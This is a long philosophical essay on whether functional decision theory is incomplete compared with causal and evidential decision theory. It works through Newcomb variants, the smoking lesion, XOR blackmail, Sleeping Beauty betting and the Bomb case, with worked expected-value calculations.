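Under determinism, Lewis's account is a partial exception to Bentham's Bulldog's claim that CDT never has to consider a case in which the initial conditions determine one act and the agent performs another. Lewis keeps a past that determines the agent's actual choice under the actual laws, and he avoids an impossible scenario only by allowing a small miracle. Kment reports that Williamson and Sandgren offer two proposals for the physics case, one of which is Daniel Nolan's and allows no miracle. It keeps the whole past and all the laws, so the closest world in which a determined agent acts differently is an impossible one. Causal decision theorists who adopt this proposal also need an account of counterpossibles. They can avoid this need by choosing Lewis's account or Kment's, whereas an FDT agent who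 supposes a different output from the function she runs has no possible world to consider.

Demski gives another reason to think that CDT must deal with counterpossibles. The physicist Max Tegmark hypothesizes that the physical universe is a mathematical structure. If so, a different act would make some mathematical fact different. Demski finds it implausible that causal decision theorists should have to reject the hypothesis or stop making decisions if they came to believe it, so he thinks it must at least be possible for physical counterfactuals to be logical counterfactuals. He admits that this is far from obvious. Causal decision theorists could also say that imagining a different act means considering a different mathematical structure, in which someone much like the agent performs that act. This would apply the flexible reading of "my algorithm" to the whole universe.

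### The parity argument

Even if CDT can avoid impossible worlds, it may be as incomplete as FDT. Yudkowsky argued in *Timeless Decision Theory* that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given. Demski repeated the point in his reply to MacAskill, saying that if FDT is incomplete because nobody has said where its graph comes from, then so is CDT.

Two LessWrong commenters extended the argument in a 2026 discussion of Bentham's Bulldog's essay. One called Pearl's definitions of causality "fairly circular". Intervening on a variable means changing it without affecting anything else, except through that variable. But "affecting" is a causal word, so we can't use interventions to explain causation to someone who doesn't already understand it. The other asked whether there is any fact about which of the worlds where an agent acts differently is closest to ours.

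Both complaints have some force. Edgington's lottery suggests that judgments of closeness rest on judgments about causes, and Kment's theory takes the notion of a causally unaffected fact as given. Pearl's method also leaves open which variable an agent should think of herself as setting. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post about Pearl's networks, finds that they give a general way to compute what "would" happen but leave at least three plausible ways to set up an agent. One of them yields the counterfactuals of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

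But an agent can lack a definition of causation and still find out what causes what. CDT could therefore depend on its input as much as FDT does and still be much easier to apply. Whether it is easier depends on how people learn the two kinds of structure.

### Learning what depends on what

Experiments can separate causes from mere correlations. In Skyrms's imaginary world, suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then about 89% of smokers get cancer, compared with about 11% of non-smokers. Now suppose researchers toss a coin for each person in a large trial to decide whether that person will smoke. The toss doesn't depend on who has the lesion, so about half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers have it, and about half of each group gets cancer. The correlation between smoking and cancer disappears,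 which shows that smoking doesn't cause the disease.

Researchers who can't run a trial can look for the patterns of conditional independence that Hebbar would use for logical facts. If they scan people for the lesion, they will find that smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, whether or not they have the lesion, so their graph needs no arrow from smoking to cancer. They may not think to look for the lesion, but they at least know what sort of evidence would correct the mistake of drawing that arrow.

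It is hard to see how anyone could randomize the output of a function, because nobody can toss a coin to decide what 6288 + 1048 comes to. An experimenter could rewire one calculator so that it displays 7337, but every other calculator would still display 7336. She could also install a different program in a robot and see whether a predictor who studies the robot changes his prediction. This would test what depends on whichever algorithm the robot runs, as on the flexible reading. But a twin running the old program in another room would not change, although under FDT the twin's choice is supposed to depend on the robot's function.

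Observation can provide part of what FDT needs. If two sealed devices give the same answers to 1,000 different sums, they very probably both add, so we can predict that they will agree on the next one. An agent could collect the same sort of evidence that another system computes her decision function. But this evidence doesn't show what a system that computes a *similar* function would have done if hers had given a different output. For example, the fact that two programs agree on 95% of problems doesn't show whether one program's output would have changed if the other's had.

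Demski was not convinced that causal structure is easier to learn. He imagined a robot that plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which always makes the same move as the robot. Demski suggested that the robot would find it easier to infer that it directly controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other. Existing methods of testing causality have no special way to handle uncertainty about logical facts, so he expected them to treat it like any other uncertainty and tend to produce the sort of structure that FDT needs.

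This example shows how evidence could favour an arrow that CDT leaves out, but what the robot learns depends on how it experiments. If it varies its moves with a pseudorandom program, which the simulation also runs from the same starting number, the two make the same move in all 1,000 rounds, and the robot concludes that it controls the simulation. If each instead takes its random moves from its own Geiger counter, they match in only about half of the rounds, and the robot concludes that it has no control, even though the two run the same decision algorithm in both experiments. Demski conceded that ordinary causal methods would find logical structure only by accident, and that it would not necessarily be the structure FDT needs.

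The robot also has many rounds in which to learn. An agent who meets Newcomb's predictor only once can't experiment on him, and neither theory requires her to. Under CDT, she can rely on what she knows about boxes in general, including that their contents don't change when someone reaches for them. Under FDT, she needs similar general knowledge about how one function's output would have differed if another's had, and nobody has yet explained how she could have acquired it.

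## What evidential decision theory leaves open

An evidential decision theorist can do without knowledge of this kind. EDT never asks what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so it needs no causal graph, no ranking of possible worlds and no account of which functions change together. The agent's probabilities and utilities are enough, because the usual formula for conditional probability supplies the rest:

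P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a)

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. She gives probability 0.495 to one-boxing and finding box B full, and 0.005 to one-boxing and finding it empty. Dividing 0.495 by 0.5 gives 0.99, her probability that the box is full given that she one-boxes. The same method gives 0.01 for two-boxing, so the expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Anyone with her probabilities and utilities will get the same figures.

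Yudkowsky and Soares accept that EDT's formula is a procedure that a person could follow or program into a machine. But they say the formula doesn't explain how the agent arrives at consistent starting probabilities, which may be difficult if she has beliefs about her own acts. Much of what EDT leaves open concerns those beliefs.

### Acts the agent is certain not to perform

If the agent is certain that she won't perform an act, P(a) is 0 and the formula requires dividing 0 by 0. Yudkowsky and Soares take EDT to ignore such acts. They conclude that an agent who must choose between $1 and $100, and is certain that she will take the $1, can't evaluate taking the $100 and so takes the $1. They credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that an EDT agent will do anything, given sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own choice.

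Schwarz rejects two assumptions in this argument: that an act with probability 0 has no defined expected utility, and that any number is greater than an undefined one. He seems clearly right about the second, since a theory that can't evaluate taking the $100 doesn't therefore recommend taking the $1. But a theory that couldn't compare $1 with $100 would still be badly incomplete, so the defence of EDT depends on rejecting the first too.

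Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues against defining conditional probability by the ratio formula. If we throw an infinitely fine dart at the line between 0 and 1, with no part of the line favored, the probability that it lands exactly on 1/4 or 3/4 is 0. Yet given that it lands on one of them, the probability that it lands on 1/4 is surely 1/2. Hájek concludes that the ratio formula only constrains conditional probabilities, and only where it doesn't require dividing by 0, so we should take conditional probability as basic and define ordinary probability in terms of it. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, notes that treating the formula as a definition has been the typical view.

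If conditional probability is basic, an agent can evaluate acts that she is certain not to perform. However, her other probabilities no longer determine the result. In the system of Karl Popper's that Hájek discusses, conditional probabilities obey a rule that implies

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B).

When P(B) is 0, both sides of the equation P(A & B) = P(A | B)P(B) are 0, whatever P(A | B) is. So an agent who is certain that she won't take the $100 note, and almost certain that it is genuine, can coherently think that it is a forgery given that she takes it. This would be strange, and we could ask her what taking the note has to do with whether it is genuine. But the rules of probability don't forbid it, so EDT needs a further input here.

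FDT can't use this remedy, at least not directly. Someone who is certain that she won't take the $100 could still take it, but it is mathematically impossible for her function to give an output that it doesn't give. Hájek excludes the impossible proposition even from the principle that every proposition has probability 1 given itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that some of FDT's supporters hope to condition on what the algorithm outputs, but that nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false logical sentences.

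Some philosophers think that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her own acts. Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington's remark that it would be absurd to have to work out how likely one is to do something before judging what would follow if one did. On one common account, a person's probability for a proposition is the price she considers fair for a bet that pays $1 if it is true. If she can decide whether the proposition is true, that price should be either $0 or $1. If these philosophers are right, a deliberating agent does not get her conditional probabilities from the ratio formula, so she cannot use the simple calculation that made EDT look so precise.

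Allowing a little uncertainty about the act doesn't remove the difficulty either. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray problem, the agent again chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. EDT endorses whichever choice she is sure she will make. If she is sure she will decide on the $1, she thinks she would take the $100 only if a ray hit her, so she values that act at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. If she is sure she will decide on the $100, she values taking the $1 at $1 − $1,000 = −$999 and takes the $100.

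The first agent takes the $1 only if she is already extremely confident that she will. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, her probability of deciding on the $100 must be below about nine in a million. It is hard to see how a sensible person could come to expect this of herself. But EDT does not rule it out, and once she expects it, her choices will confirm it.

### Does she know that she wants to smoke?

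An agent's beliefs about her own inclinations also matter in less exotic cases. In what philosophers call the tickle defence, Ellery Eells challenged the standard verdict that EDT recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. He argued that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and that people usually know what they want. Once an agent has noticed her craving, she may learn nothing more about the lesion from whether she smokes.

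Suppose there are 2,000 people, half of whom have the lesion. It produces a craving in 90% of those who have it, and 10% of the others have the craving for some other reason. 80% of the people who feel the craving smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't. The lesion affects smoking only through the craving.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **Craving, smokes** | 720 | 80 |
| **Craving, refrains** | 180 | 20 |
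| **No craving, smokes** | 10 | 90 |
| **No craving, refrains** | 90 | 810 |

If an agent doesn't know whether she has the craving, EDT recommends refraining. Of the 900 people who smoke, 730 have the lesion, as do 270 of the 1,100 who refrain. With Skyrms's cancer rates of 99% with the lesion and 1% without it, her probability of cancer is about 80.5% if she smokes and 25.1% if she refrains. The expected value of smoking is therefore about $196,000, and that of refraining is about $749,000.

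Now suppose she notices the craving. Of the 800 people who feel it and smoke, 90% have the lesion, as do 90% of the 200 who feel it and refrain. Her probability of cancer is therefore 89.2% whatever she does. Smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so EDT now recommends smoking.

The defence works only if the craving accounts for almost all of the lesion's influence on her choice. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's resolve very slightly, so that 81% rather than 80% of those with both the lesion and the craving smoke. Then refraining is about $4,700 better than smoking, even for an agent who knows she has the craving. For the defence to work, she would also have to know how strong her resolve is.

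EDT tells an agent to use all her evidence, and the usual description of the smoking lesion problem leaves out what evidence she has, so this isn't quite a gap in EDT. But whether EDT recommends smoking depends on how much a rational agent must know about her own mind, which EDT doesn't settle, and people often cite the problem as though EDT gave a single verdict. Schwarz points out that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have defended EDT by arguing that medical problems of this kind would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. If everyone followed EDT and refrained, there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. An EDT agent's beliefs can therefore be accurate only if she lives among people who choose by some other method and doesn't realize it.

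The tickle defence may also change EDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem from one-boxing to two-boxing. If the predictor relies only on an inclination that the agent can notice, her choice gives her no further evidence about box B, and she should two-box. An evidential decision theorist who wants to one-box therefore needs the prediction to depend on something that introspection doesn't reveal.

### Before or after the letter arrives

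Self-knowledge doesn't help at all in XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she would pay, or it has termites and she wouldn't.

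Given that she has received the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000. So EDT recommends paying, and it would do so even if she knew everything about her own inclinations, because the evidence comes from the letter's terms.

But suppose that she considers her policy before any letter arrives, when she thinks there is a 10% chance of termites. If her policy is to pay, she expects to lose

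0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900.

If her policy is to refuse, she expects to lose $100,000, because the letter comes only when she has termites and she never sends any money. She applies EDT's formula in both cases, but this time she refuses.

EDT's verdict also depends on whether the agent uses what she sees in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, if she sees that box B is full and uses that observation, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If she evaluates her policy before looking, and would take both boxes on seeing B empty, a policy of one-boxing when B is full is worth $990,010 and one of two-boxing is worth $11,000.

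Telling an agent to choose "the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it" doesn't specify what else to condition on. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accordingly distinguishes "updateful" from "updateless" EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares follow the usual practice and write EDT's formula so that the agent conditions on everything she has observed. On that reading, EDT has no gap here, and the updateless version is a rival theory. Anyone who says that EDT is fully specified should say which version they mean.

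### Four to one in Sleeping Beauty

An agent who does use her observations has to decide what to infer from them about when and where she is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, "thirders" hold, in line with the self-indication assumption, that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. "Halfers" hold that it should stay at 1/2, as it was before the experiment.

Hebbar's bet on tails showed that an EDT agent who is a thirder counts the second waking twice. The general calculation shows how far wrong she goes. If the bet at each waking wins w dollars on tails and loses l dollars on heads, she accepts when

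2/3 × 2w > 1/3 × l,

which means that she will risk up to $4 on heads to win $1 on tails. But over many coin tosses, the policy of accepting wins 2w half the time and loses l half the time, so it pays only if l is less than 2w. Her probabilities favor tails by 2 to 1, and she bets as though they favored it by 4 to 1.

Either way of counting the second waking would be enough by itself:

| | Counts the bets at both wakings (EDT) | Counts only the present bet (CDT) |
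|---|---|---|
| **Tails has probability 2/3** | accepts up to 4 to 1 | accepts up to 2 to 1 |
| **Tails has probability 1/2** | accepts up to 2 to 1 | accepts up to 1 to 1 |

The correct limit is 2 to 1. Thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT both reach it. The EDT thirder's limit gets further from the correct one as the number of wakings grows. If tails led to ten wakings, the correct limit would be 10 to 1, but she would accept up to 100 to 1.

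A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can exploit this. Before she goes to sleep, he offers her a bet that wins $2.60 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails. She thinks the coin is fair, so she accepts. Each time she wakes, he offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads, and she accepts that too. On heads, she wins $2.60 and loses $3, for a net loss of 40 cents. On tails, she loses $2.50 and wins $1 twice, for a net loss of 50 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

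Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a Dutch book for a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem and argues that it works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. This challenges the argument, made by some philosophers, that halfers can avoid Dutch books by adopting evidential decision theory.

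One could instead keep both EDT and the thirder's probability and accept the odd bets. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that rules for reasoning about one's location are independently justified as rules for forming beliefs, so a bad fit with EDT is no reason to reject them. Someone can have good reason to believe something even if acting on the belief turns out badly, but EDT is a theory of how to act on one's beliefs, and an agent who knows that her betting policy loses money on average has some reason to doubt that the theory is right. If she considers her policy before the experiment, she declines the bets, but then she has adopted the updateless version of EDT.

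Armstrong (2011) asks which decision Sleeping Beauty should make instead of which probability she should have. Armstrong argues that a few principles settle the variants of the problem once the decision is fully specified. For problems with agents who are not identical, Armstrong proposes a theory that relies on "self-confirming linkings" between their decisions, and claims only that following it brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. An agent who uses it still needs to know which decisions are linked to hers, and FDT has trouble answering much the same question.

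### An agent that doesn't know its own output

All three theories start with a probability function, which classically gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what an agent is certain of. Real agents don't meet this standard. Suppose an agent can buy a $1 ticket that pays $20 if the millionth decimal digit of the square root of 2 is a 7. She is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which settle the digit, but she hasn't calculated it. She would be sensible to give 7 a probability of 0.1, value the ticket at $2, and buy it. Classical probability theory permits only 0 or 1, so the ticket is worth either nothing or $20, and she can't find out which without doing the calculation.

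Under EDT, CDT and FDT, she multiplies the $20 by her probability for 7, but none of these theories determines what that probability should be. Switching theories doesn't help, because the digit doesn't depend on her choice causally, evidentially or in the sense FDT uses.

Logical uncertainty causes more trouble when it concerns the agent's own choice. If an agent knows its program and inputs but is unsure what its algorithm outputs, it doesn't have a classical probability function, so strictly speaking none of the three formulas applies to it.

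An evidential decision theorist can instead use a logical inductor's prices in the ratio formula for conditional probability. This can work until the agent learns what it will do. After that, treating conditional probability as basic doesn't obviously help, because there is no possible world where this program gives a different output on these inputs.

Demski argued in his reply to MacAskill that rival theories merely hide this problem and will eventually need logical counterfactuals too. In his view, either EDT must handle agents who can work out their own acts in advance, or its defenders must show convincingly that no agent running on a computer could do so.

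An evidential decision theorist could answer that someone who knows what she will do has finished deliberating and no longer needs advice. This is plausible if she knows it because she has compared her options, but less so if she first finds a proof of what she will do and then acts on it, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does. A simple program could apparently predict itself by some shortcut too, so Demski is right that evidential decision theorists need to explain these cases. But they can reasonably put the problem off, because it arises for EDT only when the agent learns its act too early. FDT's supporters can't, because on the standard formulation an FDT agent has to suppose a false output every time it compares two options.

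Demski's case against CDT, which rested on the idea that physics is mathematics, was weaker. A commenter objected that one can define a causal counterfactual for a physical system by suddenly changing its state and following its laws from there. Such a change may break a law of nature, but the result is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, saying that it would take more to show that CDT must deal with logical counterfactuals. CDT certainly shares FDT's need for probabilities of unproved mathematical claims, but those probabilities wouldn't determine what would have been true if a particular claim had been false.

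### Are probabilities a gap too?

EDT's recommendations depend on the agent's probabilities, which may be imprecise. Hájek describes a common way to represent vague opinions, using a set of probability functions instead of one. Suppose an agent thinks only that Newcomb's predictor is right somewhere between 50% and 90% of the time. Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,000 if the figure is 50%, but one-boxing is ahead by $799,000 if it is 90%. EDT has no rule for choosing when the functions in her set rank the options differently. She could go by the worst case, the average or something else, but any such rule would be an addition to the theory.

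Demski pointed out that people who think probabilities are subjective already accept a lot of freedom in how an agent may represent a problem. He suggested that logical counterfactuals could be subjective too. The agent's own opinion about what would have followed from a different output would then be an input to FDT, just as her probabilities are an input to EDT. She wouldn't have to discover an objective fact about what would have followed.

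But subjective probabilities are not arbitrary. Hájek discusses several principles that tie them to something outside the agent, including David Lewis's Principal Principle. According to this principle, an agent's probability for an event, given that its objective chance is x, should be x. An agent can also test her opinions by betting. If she thinks that box B is probably full given that she two-boxes, she can bet that it is full, with the bet cancelled if she one-boxes. If she two-boxes, opening the box settles the bet. But nobody can ever settle a bet on whether the box would have been full had her function given an output that it doesn't give.

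This contrast isn't perfect. If she never performs an act, any bet conditional on it is cancelled, and nobody can directly settle a bet on what a different act would have caused. For either kind of bet, though, she can look at people who did perform the act, or run an experiment. There are no cases she can look at in which her function gave its other output on the same input.

If logical counterfactuals were entirely subjective, FDT's supporters would also lose much of their argument against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT agents do badly because they imagine "malformed" scenarios, in which the choice changes but the prediction stays the same. But an agent could sincerely believe that the prediction would have stayed the same even if her function had output something else. Under FDT, she should then two-box, and supporters of a purely subjective version would have no grounds for criticizing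 her. To keep the criticism, they need at least some rules about which opinions are acceptable, such as Soares and Levinstein's rule that copies of a function change together.

Demski conceded that already having some indeterminacy is no reason to welcome more. EDT and FDT agents both need probabilities, but an FDT agent also needs opinions about logical counterfactuals, which her probabilities don't determine and her observations can't directly test.

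## When missing detail changes the recommendation

An FDT agent doesn't always need a precise opinion about what would have followed from a different output. As with her brother in the prisoner's dilemma, it depends on what is at stake. The arithmetic that follows comes from neither side of the dispute. Let r be the weight the agent gives to the prediction's depending on her algorithm, and suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time. If the opaque box may hold M dollars and the transparent box holds K dollars, one-boxing has an advantage of

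r(0.98M − K) − (1 − r)K = 0.98rM − K,

so she should one-box if r is above K/(0.98M).

With the standard payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, this threshold is about 0.001. Suppose three supporters of FDT put r at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. They calculate that one-boxing is better by $48,000, $489,000 and $930,000 respectively. They disagree about logical counterfactuals, but they all take one box.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a version of the problem with $2,000 and $1,000 at stake, which puts the threshold for r at about 0.51. The supporter who puts r at 0.05 now thinks two-boxing is better by $902, and the one who puts it at 0.5 thinks it is better by $20. The third still thinks one-boxing is better, by $862. Their choice therefore depends on how they fill the gap in FDT, which made no difference when the stakes were higher.

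A critic can answer that r has to be a probability of something. If no fact settles whether the prediction would have changed, an agent who sets r at 0.5 is like someone who assigns a 50% chance to Hamlet having type A blood. Shakespeare never specified Hamlet's blood type, so there is no fact to be uncertain about.

She could reply that the critic may be wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance, well above 0.001, that a fact of this kind exists and favours dependence. She still needs a way to compare her options in the other 98% of cases, where the prediction might depend on nothing definite. If she uses CDT there, one-boxing is $18,600 ahead at the standard stakes. If her options have no expected utility there, they have none overall. FDT doesn't include a fallback rule, so she would have to add one.

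### Verdicts that survive every way of filling the gap

An agent can also decide without assigning a probability to dependence. She can consider every acceptable way of completing FDT, and count an act as FDT's recommendation only if all of them recommend it. Some philosophers, called supervaluationists, treat vague words similarly. No exact number of hairs marks the boundary of "bald", but a man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line.

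Suppose each completion supplies its own value of r. The table shows what follows for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The ranges in the two middle rows are only illustrations.

| How the predictor works | Range of r | $1,000,000 and $1,000 | $2,000 and $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an exact copy of the agent's algorithm | 1 | One-box | One-box |
| Runs a near copy | 0.2 to 0.9 | One-box | No verdict |
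| Uses a trait that may go with shared reasoning | 0 to 0.1 | No verdict | Two-box |
| Uses a trait that merely correlates with the choice | 0 | Two-box | Two-box |

High stakes make a one-boxing verdict more secure, because even a little dependence is enough to justify one-boxing, but for the same reason they make a two-boxing verdict less secure. Suppose the predictor knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and some completions allow that if she had reasoned differently, a few other Scots would have too. The completions can then disagree at the standard stakes but agree on two-boxing when only $2,000 is at stake.

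This method partly answers the charge of indeterminacy. It doesn't require any one completion to be correct, so a critic can't prove FDT empty just by showing that no completion is correct. But the critic can ask what makes a completion acceptable. If FDT's supporters had to accept a completion on which only the agent's own act changes, the acceptable completions would never all recommend one-boxing. Supporters can exclude that completion for exact copies, because two systems that compute the same function on the same input must get the same answer. They have no equally good reason to exclude zero for a near copy, and if they can't exclude it, FDT no longer recommends one-boxing in the second row.

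### What different readers derive from FDT

If FDT were completely empty, readers could only guess at its recommendations, and three of them seem to disagree about Newcomb's problem. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, Kocurek that it recommends one-boxing, and Bentham's Bulldog that it recommends nothing unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent.

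Much of this disagreement is about the predictor. Kocurek supposes that the predictor has some reliable indicator of how the agent's algorithm behaves, whereas MacAskill is thinking of predictors who go by birthplace or past behaviour. Bentham's Bulldog gives all three answers, saying when introducing FDT that it recommends one-boxing if the predictor runs an algorithm very much like the agent's, and two-boxing if the predictor merely checks whether she had a professor who two-boxed. The later claim that FDT recommends nothing concerns what its supporters are entitled to conclude about algorithms that are similar but not the same.

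Some supporters also agree with MacAskill about what FDT recommends when the predictor uses nationality. One commenter on his essay, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, proposes that the agent ask whether the predictor uses features she can control. She can't control where she was born, so she should two-box. But another commenter points out that Scots might be known for following FDT, in which case FDT might recommend one-boxing. So even readers who know that the predictor uses nationality may need to know why nationality correlates with one choice or the other.

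*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) details the predictor's method in a version of Newcomb's problem that someone with enough money and "flexible ethical principles" could actually run. The predictor sorts participants into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and looks up how often earlier participants in each category took one box. He sometimes randomizes his predictions so that he is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Participants then have plenty of time to think, but they know nothing that would let them work out the prediction before choosing.

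This last condition excludes some familiar stories. Neal discusses one in which the predictor asks a philosophy graduate student only whether she is one, and her classmates plainly favour two-boxing. She can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides, just as if she could see inside it. For a genuine Newcomb problem, she must not know what most people in her category do.

Neal argues that participants should two-box, but can't determine what FDT recommends. FDT might recommend two-boxing, because the predictor doesn't model anyone's decision function. In that case, its supporters lose a major argument for it, since participants who follow FDT will tend to leave with less money than one-boxers, as CDT's followers do. Or it might recommend one-boxing, because the predictions are based on earlier participants, who had decision functions of their own. An agent who imagines her function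 giving a different output might then imagine that some of them chose differently too. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and doesn't pursue it.

Suppose, to simplify, that 1,000 people in the agent's category have taken part, that 800 of them one-boxed, and that the predictor goes by the majority. As with the Scots who read the fairy tale, the prediction changes with her output only if enough of the others shared her reasoning. Here, more than 300 of the 800 must have run her function on relevantly similar inputs. Knowing how many did would settle the question, but the records show only how many people made each choice. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that more than 300 ran her function, she should one-box at the standard stakes, because that chance is worth $10,000 to her and taking both boxes would gain her only $1,000.

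Neal has removed nearly all the vagueness from Newcomb's problem, but FDT's verdict is still unclear. This is better evidence of a gap in FDT than the apparent disagreement between MacAskill and Kocurek, which may come from the different predictors they have in mind.

According to Neal, nearly perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. There is a 50% chance that she is real and loses $1,000 by one-boxing, and a 50% chance that she is simulated and secures $1,000,000 for the real participant. One-boxing is therefore better by

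0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it too. This argument assumes that a simulation can be conscious and that the simulated participant wants the real one to get the money. If both assumptions are right, FDT differs from CDT here only if the predictor uses something more accurate than categories but not accurate enough to be conscious. Neal doubts that anyone can yet say whether there are such cases. If there are, many of them will presumably involve near copies, and it is for near copies that FDT's supporters most need a measure of dependence.

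### Can FDT be both empty and wrong?

FDT's critics say that it recommends too little, and also that it makes at least one terrible recommendation, in a case MacAskill calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put the bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life ahead of her.

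CDT and EDT recommend Right. MacAskill says FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm had output "Left", the simulation would have done the same and there would be no bomb. This violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, by which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most.

One of MacAskill's commenters asks whether the simulated agent sees a bomb, a detail missing from the case. If she doesn't, she takes Left because it is safe and free, so the predictor expects Left and leaves that box empty. A real agent who nevertheless sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a very rare mistake. Her choice on seeing the bomb had no effect on the prediction, so even UDT recommends Right. UDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

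With that detail added, we can calculate the expected loss from each policy. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. A policy of taking Left even when she sees a bomb has an expected loss of D/10²⁴ dollars, while a policy of taking Right when she sees one has an expected loss of about $100. So the first policy is better unless D is more than 10²⁶.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a similar case. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates the agent and wakes her only if he predicts that she will cut off her own leg thirty years later for no benefit. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT recommends cutting off her leg even though she has already been awake for thirty years.

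If FDT makes these recommendations, it can't also be true that it makes none. The critics could instead present the two charges as a dilemma:

1. If FDT's supporters can't fill the gap, FDT recommends nothing.
2. If they fill it in any way they would accept, FDT recommends Left in Bomb.
3. So FDT is either empty or wrong.

This seems to be the fairest reading of MacAskill, who allows that major work might solve the problems about dependence but thinks FDT "in any form" will violate Guaranteed Payoffs. It also fits Bentham's Bulldog, who refers to the recommendations FDT "supposedly gives".

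The dilemma is consistent, but its second premise makes the first a weaker objection. If every acceptable way of completing FDT recommends Left, then in a clear sense FDT already recommends Left, even with the detail still missing. Bentham's Bulldog would have to give up the claim that FDT gives no answer in any situation, though a critic might gladly do so in exchange for a clear counterexample.

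The critics could also say that Bomb is an exception because the predictor simulates the agent. This fits the view that FDT gives verdicts only about exact simulations, provided that the predictor's tiny failure rate comes from an accident and not from a difference between the two algorithms. But it doesn't fit the leg case, where the simulation is only "highly correlated" with the agent. Bentham's Bulldog could still get a verdict there from the stakes. If waking up is worth W dollars to the agent and keeping her leg is worth L, FDT recommends cutting it off when 0.998rW exceeds L. If W is large enough, a small r is enough. But by the same reasoning, FDT recommends one-boxing against a near copy when $1,000,000 is at stake, and Bentham's Bulldog insists that FDT gives no answer in that case.

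MacAskill has a similar difficulty. He used his example of two calculators to argue that whether even a simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how one reads its symbols. If one reads them so that it doesn't, he would have to say that FDT recommends Right in Bomb. So he can press both objections only if he sets the calculator argument aside when he discusses Bomb, as the dilemma allows.

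### Why Bomb doesn't depend on the gap

Demski denies that Bomb has much to do with logical counterfactuals. He points out that it can be written as an ordinary one-player game, in which a strategy assigns a choice to each possible observation. The description of the case fixes the probability of each outcome under each strategy. The strategy with the highest expected utility includes taking Left on seeing a bomb, and finding it doesn't require supposing anything impossible. CDT's advice corresponds to the further requirement that a strategy be best from every point in the game onwards.

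If this is right, FDT's supporters can't escape Bomb by saying their theory is unfinished. They could escape it by letting the agent keep her knowledge of the bomb while she supposes a different output, as in Hebbar's "cut only" theory. She would then take Right, so MacAskill's claim about every form of FDT is a little too strong. But Yudkowsky and Soares seem to rule this out in a passage MacAskill quotes, where they say that an FDT agent compares hypothetical scenarios "even if that means imagining worlds in which her observations were different".

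Demski accepts the verdict. He compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now says the bet was irrational. He also thinks anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. An agent who takes Left will almost never face the bomb, so he judges her by how she does across everything that might have happened.

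MacAskill objects that judging acts by earlier probabilities gives absurd advice. It would mean that someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus should choose avocado even after tasting both and finding that she prefers hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by her earlier probabilities was to choose whichever she turned out to prefer. This answers the objection, because no predictor in the sandwich case responds to what she would do with her new information. Demski's reply doesn't address the view that the agent in Bomb should stop caring about the policy once she can see the bomb.

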